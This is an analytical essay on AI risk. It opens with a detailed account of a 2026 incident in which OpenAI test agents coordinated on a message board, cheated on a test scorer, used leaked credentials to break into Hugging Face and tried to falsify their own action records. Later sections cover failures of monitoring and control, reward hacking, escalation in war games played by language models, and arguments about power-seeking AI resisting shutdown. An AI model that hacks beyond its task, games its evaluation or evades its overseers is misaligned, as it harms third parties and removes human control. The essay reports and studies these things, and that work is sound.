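OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. From 7 July the company launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose cybersecurity filters OpenAI had switched off for the test.

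The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness could not be used to reach the flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a request for help in an internal service that many agents shared. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The first agent passed its notes to a newer one with a much larger computing budget, which began assigning work to others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that, while active, this second agent issued about 10% of all assignments in the service. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it.

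The agents did most of this work to fool the program that scored the test. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this. The agents could have passed with the flags they already had, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

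The agents turned to Hugging Face to look for records of other test runs. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and early the next morning it found a way to read files on the company's servers. After another agent confirmed this, hundreds stopped their other work and joined in. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the board took part.

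The agents gained high-level access to several groups of Hugging Face servers and copied some private data. Hugging Face says the only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

### Detection and containment

No agent warned a human. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered doing so. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

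The attack first slowed early on 12 July, when many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Nobody has explained why, but the investigators think some outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later.

Agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. On 19 July a security alert flagged unusual activity, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company found out when its staff asked for the stolen credentials to be revoked and learned that they no longer worked.

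The alert came 11 days after the first message on the board, but OpenAI dates the first such note between agents to 12 May, during training. An internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access later that month. On 4 July, heavy use by agents crashed the shared service, and engineers rebuilt it, incidentally erasing an earlier message board. The people leading the repair did not know about the board or understand why it mattered, and the tests resumed.

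The public account has changed several times since July. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) records that OpenAI added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on other services, and that Astra, its next major model, was not involved. On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI. His complaint alleges that the company told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of these incidents public. No court has tested the claim, and IBTimes UK points out that it does not mean 80 successful attacks.

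### What the agents were trying to do

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, whereas Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they wanted solutions from Hugging Face's datasets that would let them pass the test. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. About 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records.

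OpenAI's report, published the same day, still describes looking up solutions online as a primary motive. The disagreement is fairly small, because in both accounts the agents were trying to get a passing score. A record of an earlier attempt could reveal both a solution and how it was scored, and the investigators say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

The figures on motive are much less certain than those on what happened. The investigators could count messages by tracing posts back to the agents that wrote them, and they estimate that their transcripts captured slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to classify motives, and did not have time to check its classifications in detail. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. They saw no sign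 that it lied to them but couldn't rule it out.

The evidence also consists largely of the agents' written reasoning, which may omit some of what drives their behaviour. Many agents aimed to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small, obvious tests of this. In the cases the investigators saw, the stated purpose was to deceive the scorer. They found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people, though skilful deception would have been harder to detect. The finding that the agents were cheating on a test is therefore well supported, but the finding that they had no plan against humans is more tentative.

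### A failure of security

One interpretation is that the breach was a case of ordinary bad engineering. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance.

OpenAI's own tests partly support this. The company had left out many of the safeguards it uses in its public products to measure what the models could do. It later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But it improved that system using what it had learned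 from the incident, which gave the system an advantage it would not have against a new kind of misbehaviour.

A developer can also detect a problem without stopping it promptly. According to the California complaint, OpenAI detected another escape within minutes on 20 September, but the training run continued for two more hours until people intervened.

### Learned cheating

Security failures made the attack possible but don't explain why the agents attempted it. OpenAI initially understood the incident mainly as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* now attributes the intrusion to models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

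Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the internal model and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and test code, which training then reinforced. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common during training. OpenAI believes these started because it had trained agents to work together on some tasks, and the habit carried over to tasks they were supposed to do alone.

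The scoring may have made cheating more attractive. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors pointed out that an agent got the same failing grade whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*. Suppose a pass is worth 1, an honest failure 0, and cheating succeeds with probability p. If being caught costs nothing extra, cheating is worth p on average, so even a tiny chance of success makes it the better choice. If being caught costs c, cheating pays only when

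p − (1 − p)c > 0, or p > c/(1 + c)

With c = 1, the agent gains from cheating only if its chance of going undetected is above 50%, and with c = 9, only if it is above 90%. Giving credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible would raise this threshold further, and OpenAI says it is training its models with rewards of this kind. But a heavy penalty alone could teach agents to hide their cheating better.

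This reading doesn't easily explain why some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help others. One agent still had a very large budget when others urged it to end its run early for an experiment, and it agreed. Many of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances, which partly explains their behavior, and training to cooperate may explain the rest.

### What the group added

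An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so an agent working alone can never use what it learns from being scored. Agents on the board avoided this limit by arranging for information to reach other agents after their own submissions. Wijk and colleagues think even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have matched some of the group's achievements.

The group also weakened its members' objections. OpenAI describes an agent that paused after recognising it had no permission to attack Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. A different agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but noted that the task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

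Agents also influenced each other towards restraint. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea, saying it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped it. A few agents refused to join the attack.

The group was often badly organised. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan. Individual skill also mattered, since one agent found both the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face. But that agent was looking for credentials because another had asked for them on the board, and a third later used the group's discoveries to get much deeper into the company's systems.

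Sharing discoveries can matter more than the number of agents. Suppose an attack needs three discoveries and each agent has an independent 1% chance of making each one. The chance that a single agent makes all three is 0.01³, or one in a million. If 700 agents work separately, the chance that at least one of them makes all three is only about 0.07%. If they share everything, each discovery has to be made only once. The chance that at least one agent makes a given discovery is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9%, so the chance that the group makes all three is about 99.7%.

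The 1% figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that agents succeed or fail independently. Copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places, so the real benefit was probably smaller. The best way to measure the benefit would be to give the same agents the same tasks with and without a shared board. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They also say it is hard to know how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

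The three readings are compatible. Better monitoring could have stopped the attack regardless of the agents' goals, and agents trained to stop at impossible tasks might never have looked for a message board. The evidence for the group's contribution is the least conclusive because nobody has published a comparison with isolated agents, but the scale of the attack is hard to explain without that contribution.

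### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues had already described a more general danger from groups of agents. They call it patchwork AGI, meaning general intelligence that first appears in a network of less capable agents with different skills.

They illustrate this with a financial report. One agent takes the request and asks a second to find news and company filings. A third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to look for trends. The first agent then combines the results. In a larger network, agents could also buy skills from one another, or borrow them directly without a coordinator. People could be part of such a network too, for example by doing physical jobs the agents assign them.

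How soon this could happen depends partly on cost. If agents remain expensive to set up and connect, the network will stay sparse. Common communication standards would help agents find one another and pass on work. The network's abilities could then grow gradually, or jump when somebody introduces a better program for distributing tasks.

People might not notice, because there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields. Another sign would be a stable cluster of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

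The July incident is good evidence for part of this hypothesis, that agents can organise themselves, but weak evidence that specialists could combine into a general intelligence. Agents formed a large working group within days, and one became a coordinator without any person appointing it. But nearly all of them were copies of one model, so they divided the work more by what information and remaining budget each had than by skill. The group's abilities were also mostly limited to hacking and cheating.

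### The proposed safeguards

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: rules for the market in which agents deal with one another, basic safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The market would be separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved gateways, and people would check the agents' work before it affected the real world.

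The layers are supposed to make up for one another's weaknesses, which works only if they fail for largely unrelated reasons. They failed together at OpenAI, where the isolated environment let the agents out, their training did not restrain them, and the usual monitoring was not running on these tests. Two of these failures made each other worse, because OpenAI had reduced its safeguards in the same tests where it relied on isolation to contain the agents.

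Market incentives might also have had little effect. The agents on the board mostly gave their discoveries away, and Wijk and colleagues found that explicit trades were a very small share of messages. A reputation system would need reliable identities, which the board lacked at first. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically, though at least one seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

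### From Drexler's services to a distributed superintelligence

Tomašev and colleagues trace their idea to Eric Drexler's *Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). They say Drexler argued that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many coordinated services, each limited to a particular task, than from one all-purpose agent. They focus on what such a system would mean for safety.

A collection of limited services may be easier to control than a single superintelligence, but only if the services stay within their limits. In July, each agent had a narrow task and instructions to use only the specified weakness, but hundreds of agents went beyond those limits.

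RAND, an American research organisation, claimed in 2026 that a distributed superintelligence already exists. This is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's definition, which excludes companies and the scientific community. The claim is easier to defend under a looser definition that counts any network able to do what no individual can. But science and large companies may have met that definition long before modern AI, so the claim would be less informative about a new danger.

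The July agents would be a poor example of a superintelligence on either definition, because they spent days trying to get past a check that did not exist. Their attack harmed Hugging Face despite this mistake.

### Whether many AIs would check one another

The technology writer Ramez Naam was more hopeful, arguing in November 2026 that many competing AIs check one another. If so, many powerful systems might be safer than one, because the others would be able to resist any system that tried to take over and would have a reason to do so.

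On 11 July the agents at OpenAI did little to check one another. More than 90% of the established ones joined the attack, and none told a human. But they were not really competitors, because one agent's pass did not hurt the others, and a general way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. The incident therefore shows that having many AIs is not enough by itself to make them check one another, but it does not show what would happen if their interests conflicted.

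Using different models may not be enough either, because competitors can still cooperate at somebody else's expense if it benefits them. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the break-in alongside those running on the internal model, though both models came from OpenAI. In Lee's pricing experiments, profits were highest in a market that mixed Gemini and Claude agents, whose models came from rival companies.

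The best evidence for Naam's view is that Hugging Face, which had its own systems to protect, locked the agents out six days before OpenAI's alert. Separate organisations with different interests were a better check than hundreds of agents inside one company.

AI systems can also help when people assign them to monitor other AI systems. OpenAI found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. However, when Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as a reviewer, it described one agent's plainly malicious act without making clear that the act was malicious. A reviewer from a rival company might be stricter, but the incident did not test that.

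### Interaction risk or loss of control

The case belongs to both categories. The message board let agents combine discoveries and encourage one another, so interaction made the attack larger and probably more successful. Unlike the trading programs in the Flash Crash, these agents did not follow their instructions. Perrow's normal accidents can happen when every part works as intended, but here many of the parts were themselves unsafe.

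OpenAI lost control in the sense that its agents attacked another company for days without OpenAI knowing. People fear a much greater loss of control from a superintelligence. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could shut the agents down. The published reports give no sign that the agents resisted, and some had already volunteered for experiments that would end their own runs. The events also unfolded over days, so anyone watching would have had time to intervene. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

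The two problems need separate remedies, as OpenAI discovered before the attack. In early July, its engineers erased the first message board but didn't change the agents' tendency to look for one. The agents built a new board within about a day of the tests restarting.

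## Whether many smaller failures could add up to an irreversible catastrophe

None of the failures described so far was permanent. US share prices recovered within minutes, Spain had power again within 16 hours, and OpenAI could shut its agents down once it knew what they were doing. Anyone who argues that such failures could end in an existential catastrophe has to explain what would prevent recovery.

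Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, suggests that society might recover only partly from each shock and so be weaker when the next one arrives. This is the idea behind her accumulative route to catastrophe.

The decisive and accumulative routes differ in how damage spreads, as well as in speed. On the decisive route, a superintelligence with harmful goals would be a single source of damage, and its access to factories, networks and energy would let it affect everything at once. On the accumulative route, many ordinary AI systems each damage the part of society they touch, and the damage spreads only where those parts depend on one another. Kasirzadeh draws this route as a zigzag, because societies partly recover after each shock but also become more fragile. She compares it with climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do permanent harm.

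### When partial recovery is enough

A simple calculation shows when partial recovery would keep a society safe. Suppose it collapses once it has suffered 100 units of damage, each shock adds 30, and a fraction u of the existing damage is still there when the next shock arrives. Just after the nth shock, the damage is

D = 30(1 + u + u² + … + uⁿ⁻¹)

As the shocks continue, D approaches 30/(1 − u), the same kind of sum that described selling in the Flash Crash. The society eventually collapses if more than 70% of the damage remains when the next shock arrives. If 80% remains, the damage after successive shocks is 30, 54, 73, 89 and 101, so the fifth shock causes collapse although it is no worse than the first. If half remains, the total never reaches 60 and the society can survive such shocks indefinitely.

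These numbers are invented, but they show what evidence the accumulative hypothesis needs. Besides a growing count of AI incidents, researchers would have to show that societies repair the damage too slowly, or that each shock slows later repairs. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that nobody has yet built and validated a model of this kind, and that the early signs of an approaching threshold are an open question.

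### Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040

She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices are part of almost everything people do. Several harms have been growing separately. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments watch their citizens, who censor themselves in response. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

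These harms weaken the institutions that would normally deal with them. People no longer know which official statements to believe. A universal basic income might have helped the unemployed, but companies resist the taxes that would pay for it. The world economy has also split into blocs led by the United States and China, with separate technology and rival digital currencies, so countries find it harder to act together.

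The collapse then happens quickly:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, leaving billions of people without electricity.
2. Financial markets, which AI had already made unstable, crash.
3. Riots break out, and years of disinformation make it harder for governments to restore order.
4. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more errors because conditions have changed so much.
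5. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Parts of this scenario have precedents, since power failures have spread between networks and trading programs have deepened a crash. But the trigger is a poor test of Kasirzadeh's hypothesis that a modest disturbance could bring down a weakened society, because the attack she describes would be a disaster even for a healthy one. The attack is also deliberate, not an accident of interacting systems. A better test would be whether a shock the size of the Iberian blackout could destroy a society that had already suffered the other harms.

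The scenario ends with an extremely difficult recovery and the potential for irreversible collapse. It doesn't explain why the survivors could not eventually rebuild.

### The polycrisis argument

Adam Bales, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, makes a related argument but focuses more on how one harm worsens another. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales 2025) divides the argument into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, their interaction will make the overall damage much worse than the sum of the separate harms, and the result will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. Bales claims only that this path is plausible enough to deserve further study, and compares his work to NASA's study of how a space mission might fail, which doesn't require proof that it will.

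Bales begins with a world much like the present one. No single country or company dominates, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI pursues a goal without limit, as the paperclip machine does. The harms in this world include cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and concentrated wealth.

He then gives four reasons why such harms might make society less able to respond to other harms. Inequality can turn people against their government, and the resulting conflict weakens the state. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Wealthy people, who have the most power to act, may have the least reason to because they can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is. In the calculation above, each would raise u, the share of damage that remains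 when the next shock arrives.

Bales deliberately concentrates on how things could go wrong. He leaves aside the possibility that AI improves cyber defence more than cyberattacks, and he notes that a dramatic accident might lead to regulation that prevents other harms. These omissions are reasonable in a study of possible failures, but they mean we can't use the paper to judge how likely the failure is. Bales gives no probabilities, and a chain of plausible steps can be improbable as a whole. If the first of the three claims had an even chance of being true, and each later claim had an even chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three being true would be one in eight.

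His account of the final step is more specific than Kasirzadeh's. In one version, a few governments or companies use AI to gain extreme power and then use that power to keep it. In another, organisations keep handing decisions to AI because those that refuse fall behind competitors, until AI makes most of the decisions that shape society. The harms could also make it easier for AI to seize power deliberately, because a divided society would be slower to notice and resist.

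Some of these endings require a weak state, while a lasting dictatorship requires a strong one. Bales answers that different countries could have different outcomes, or that a state could first become weak, which would make a coup possible. Either way, people could permanently lose the chance of a good future even if civilisation keeps functioning.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops this possibility in detail. It argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because they need people to function. If AI can replace human work and thought in all three, that reason disappears, and people may lose their influence even if no AI ever tries to take over.

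Companies need workers, so workers can bargain, strike or leave. Workers also spend their wages on things that people want. If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff, including managers, loses business to one that replaces them. As people earn a smaller share of income, companies have less reason to produce what people need.

Culture has depended on people to create ideas and pass them on, so an idea that badly harms the people who hold it may spread less well. If AI systems come to produce most of what people read and watch, and also keep them company, ideas could spread because they hold attention, even if they do their audience no good.

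Governments depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator has to keep enough of them content. A government that taxed automated companies and used machines for policing would have less reason to listen to its citizens. States that live on oil revenue are in a roughly similar position, because their rulers depend less on taxing citizens. Elections might continue, but voters would have little to bargain with if the government ignored the result.

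People normally use one social system to correct another, for example by voting for laws that restrain companies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this may fail if people are losing influence over all of these systems at once. Companies with growing economic power can influence both politics and the media, and the resulting policies can make society depend on AI even more.

Disempowerment can be relative, where people lose influence compared with AI but may still live well, or absolute, where they can no longer secure even their basic needs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how widespread automation could leave people unable to afford to survive. A guaranteed income could prevent that poverty, but it would not restore people's influence, and whoever controlled the payments could end them.

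Gradual disempowerment differs from the collapse Kasirzadeh describes in both cause and outcome. It needs no triggering event, and factories and government offices might work better than ever while it happens. A circuit breaker would have no price crash or machine failure to detect.

One weakness in the argument is that people can have influence without working. Pensioners vote, own shares and often do well in politics, and in principle everyone could live as they do. But pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's work, and their property is only as secure as the courts and police that protect it. No society has yet tested whether voting and property rights survive when the state needs nobody's labour.

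### A slow decline followed by a sudden breakdown

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had earlier described a loss of influence that ends in a sudden breakdown in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true. He argues that AI would greatly increase people's ability to pursue measurable goals, and that the gap between the measure and what people want would grow.

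A police force that tries to lower its crime figures might hide its failures and suppress complaints. People would notice some of these problems and correct the measures. But as the systems became more complex, people would need AI to make the corrections, and that AI would also pursue something measurable. Christiano thinks there might never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because many people would be getting richer.

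The second part of Christiano's account is about AI systems that seek influence. Developers train systems by trying many variations and keeping those that perform well. A system that seeks influence has good reason to perform well, because people give more responsibility to systems that seem useful. Tests might not filter out such a system, since behaving well on them would be its best way to gain influence. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems.

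Some AI systems would fail visibly along the way. For example, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear. People would fix these small failures, but Christiano points out that successfully fixing them could leave people without a larger warning that would justify expensive precautions.

Eventually society might depend so much on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Influence-seeking systems would then have less reason to behave, because they could do better in the aftermath of a breakdown than under human institutions. The breakdown would probably start during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack. A few systems would malfunction and create conditions that other systems had never encountered in training, causing them to fail too.

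A catastrophe made up of smaller AI failures would resemble one of Perrow's normal accidents, except that survivors of an ordinary accident can repair the machinery. Christiano says the key difference is that powerful, influence-seeking systems would remain and be too sophisticated to remove. This could happen without visible destruction. For example, military leaders might give an order and find that the automated forces did not carry it out.

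The AI systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a breakdown, so they might restrain the others, as established companies often support rules that keep a market stable. Whether they would do so depends on their goals and how well they could coordinate. The 2019 essay settles neither question, which leaves a gap in the account.

### Flash war

All these processes could take years. In war, fast interactions between machines could lead to mass death much sooner, because the machines control weapons. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, calls this danger a "flash war", after the Flash Crash, in his book *Army of None* (2018). Autonomous weapons on opposing sides could react to each other and escalate a crisis before commanders understood what was happening.

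Suppose ten rounds of retaliation separate a border clash from a nuclear strike. Diplomats would have five days to stop the conflict if governments took 12 hours to decide on each response, but only five minutes if machines responded in 30 seconds.

Stock exchanges can halt trading for everyone, but no authority can halt both armies in a war. Rival states also keep their military software secret, so neither can test how its systems would interact with the other's. Each side might prefer slower weapons if the other agreed to the same limit, but a side that slows down alone risks losing.

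A false alarm in 1983 shows the value of delay. A Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be wrong because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. An automated system that treated the warning as reliable might have recommended retaliation.

However, a flash war would not automatically become a nuclear war. In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. As long as governments follow such a rule, autonomous weapons could start a conventional battle in seconds, but a person would still have to order a nuclear attack, which could kill hundreds of millions. Even so, that person might have only a few minutes to decide, and might rely on AI for nearly everything they knew about the situation.

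### War games played by language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated interactions between eight fictional countries. In each simulation, one language model played all eight. Every turn, each country chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace talks to a full nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. Each simulation lasted 14 turns and began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis.

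All five models tested showed some escalation, often in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up their arsenals in response to one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the training that companies use to make models follow instructions and avoid harm. Its behavior is weak evidence about the models people normally use, but the other four models escalated too.

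In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The players could bluff by announcing one intention and then doing something else. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which have a smaller yield and are meant for the battlefield. Full-scale nuclear attacks on the other country were rare. No model surrendered or withdrew, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a deadline but much more aggressive when time was running out.

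The 95% figure comes from games in which no one could die, so it is not an estimate of what would happen in a real crisis. The models may have treated the games as fiction or as contests to win. The available actions and the wording of the rules can also affect the result. Payne's games had no human players, so they can't show whether people would have escalated less under the same rules.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with teams simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Their choices were broadly similar, but the models could be more aggressive and differed from the experts on particular actions. The similarity makes it harder to dismiss the models' behaviour as nonsense, but also suggests that some of their aggression may reflect how people play war games.

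None of these experiments tests the central claim about flash war, that machines could escalate too quickly for people to stop them, because the games proceed in turns and nobody tries to intervene. The experiments provide evidence about the judgement of models that might advise a commander, so they are most relevant when a leader has a few minutes to decide and an AI system recommends an attack.

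### From large harm to irreversible harm

In a passage of *The Precipice* (2020) that Kasirzadeh quotes, the philosopher Toby Ord reserves "catastrophe" for a single decisive event, "the point where we failed", rather than a series of setbacks. Yet he defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, a definition Bales also uses, and his examples include a permanent dictatorship, which a slow process could produce. There would still be a last moment at which people could have changed course, but they might recognise it only years later, if at all. Ord's wording therefore doesn't rule out an existential catastrophe that builds up gradually, although it does rule out adding up harms from which people can recover.

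History gives a stronger reason for doubt. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population in the 14th century, and European societies survived. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any past civilisation, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. This shows that harm can spread quickly, but not that it would last, and the same connections helped to distribute vaccines. Interconnection could, however, remove outside help. A country recovering from a local disaster can import food, equipment and expertise, but after a global collapse there might be nowhere to import them from.

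Recovery would also be harder if several crises happened together. Suppose that a financial crisis, a major war and a prolonged power failure each occur in 10% of years. If they are independent, all three coincide about once in 1,000 years. But if one raises the chance of another to 50%, and those two together raise the chance of the third to 50%, all three coincide about once in 40 years. Common causes and links between crises matter more here than the frequency of each one. Such a coincidence could overwhelm emergency services that can handle any one of the crises, but the catastrophe would be irreversible only if the damage lasted after the crises ended.

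Slow change should also give people time to react. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline. People in their scenarios mostly watch, but real people organise, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and Hollywood writers fought for limits on AI in 2023. Countries also differ. The European Union's stronger protection for workers may help it absorb the loss of jobs, and a failure in one country could warn the others.

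This is a good objection to any claim that the decline is inevitable, but resistance may fail. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Kulveit and colleagues expect good intentions to give way to competition because a country that restricts AI may lose business or military power to one that doesn't. Jedlička himself expects a struggle between people who depend on the AI industry and people who have lost their work or independence to it. Such a conflict could halt the decline or become one of the shocks.

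Having more time helps only if people can still fix the problem. Engineers ended the AWS outage by slowing or disabling automation and doing some of the work themselves. If a company had run its systems entirely with AI for 20 years, it might have nobody who could do that. Switching the AI off would then stop the service as well as the fault. The damage would be reversible in principle, but each year of dependence would make it harder to reverse, and people would have to accept the disruption before the danger was obvious. Jedlička describes a similar lock-in with railways, where an early choice of track width became hard to change once others had built around it.

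However, people can recover lost skills by training new engineers and reopening old factories, though this may take decades. Permanent harm is easier to explain if something keeps preventing recovery, such as a dictatorship with an automated army or AI systems that defend their own influence. Christiano's ending and Bales's lasting dictatorship are therefore stronger cases for irreversibility than a blackout followed by riots. Both also require much more capable AI than the trading programs of 2010 or the automation in the Spanish grid, and Christiano's requires AI that works against human control.

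## A single superintelligence that escapes human control

A superintelligence that defeated people's attempts to correct it would be the clearest example of AI that prevents recovery. Nobody has built such a system, so the case for worrying about it depends on an argument and any current evidence about that argument's premises.

### Five premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. People can build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, hacking and persuasion.
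2. Companies and governments have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. These systems may end up with goals that differ from the ones their developers intended.
4. Power helps with almost any goal and shutdown gets in its way, so the systems would tend to seek power and avoid shutdown.
5. A system that succeeded could stop people from correcting the mistake, so they might get no second attempt.

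The premise about incentives is the easiest to check. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI, and that Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she co-founded, to lead similar work at OpenAI. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes an industry pursuing automated AI research despite prominent researchers' warnings that it could threaten humanity's existence.

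People may use a dangerous AI system even if they know about the danger. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees smarter than humans. The chimpanzees will design vaccines and election campaigns in return for food, but would seize power if that got them more food. Even people who knew this would find it hard to refuse a vaccine during a pandemic, and politicians who refused the chimpanzees' advice might lose to rivals who took it.

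Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, supports the third premise. For example, if someone builds a program to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will make it better at losing. The thesis implies that a very intelligent system would not automatically have good goals, but it doesn't show that the goals would be bad. Intelligence and good goals might still tend to go together in practice.

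Developers may well produce a superintelligence with bad goals because, as in Christiano's account, they keep the systems that perform well without directly choosing or understanding the goals behind the behaviour. Carlsmith points out that penalising a system for lying might teach it only to avoid lies that people would detect.

The paperclip story illustrates the fourth premise. Bostrom calls this idea instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals would converge on the same intermediate ones. Suppose an agent can end up in one of ten situations. One is shutdown, and the agent can reach the other nine only while it is running. If the agent ranked the ten at random, shutdown would come first one time in ten, so 90% of possible goals would give it a reason to stay on. With 100 situations, the figure is 99%. But developers don't pick goals at random, and they may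 be able to train a system that accepts shutdown. The premise also applies only to systems that plan ahead and understand how power would help them achieve their goals.

The last premise makes this problem unlike ordinary engineering. AWS could repair its software after the October 2025 outage because its engineers were still in control. Developers of a superintelligence would have to rely on what they had learned from weaker systems, which might have behaved well only because they had no chance of taking control.

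Carlsmith expects warning signs. Weaker systems might lie, break out of their test environments or tamper with their own rewards, and people would catch them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 fit that description well. But people may recognise a problem without being able to solve it. More capable systems will also be better at predicting what people would catch, so warning signs could become rarer even if the systems' goals have not improved.

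### Good's intelligence explosion

In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person would also be better than people at designing machines. It could therefore build a better machine, which could build a better one still. He predicted an "intelligence explosion", after which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind", as quoted in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*.

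Such a loop can also die out. Suppose that each gain in an AI's ability leads it to find another gain g times as large. The formula for the falling price in the Flash Crash applies here too. If g is 0.5, the gains add up to only twice the original improvement, but if g is 1 or more, they continue until something like a shortage of chips stops them. Research usually gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, which lowers g.

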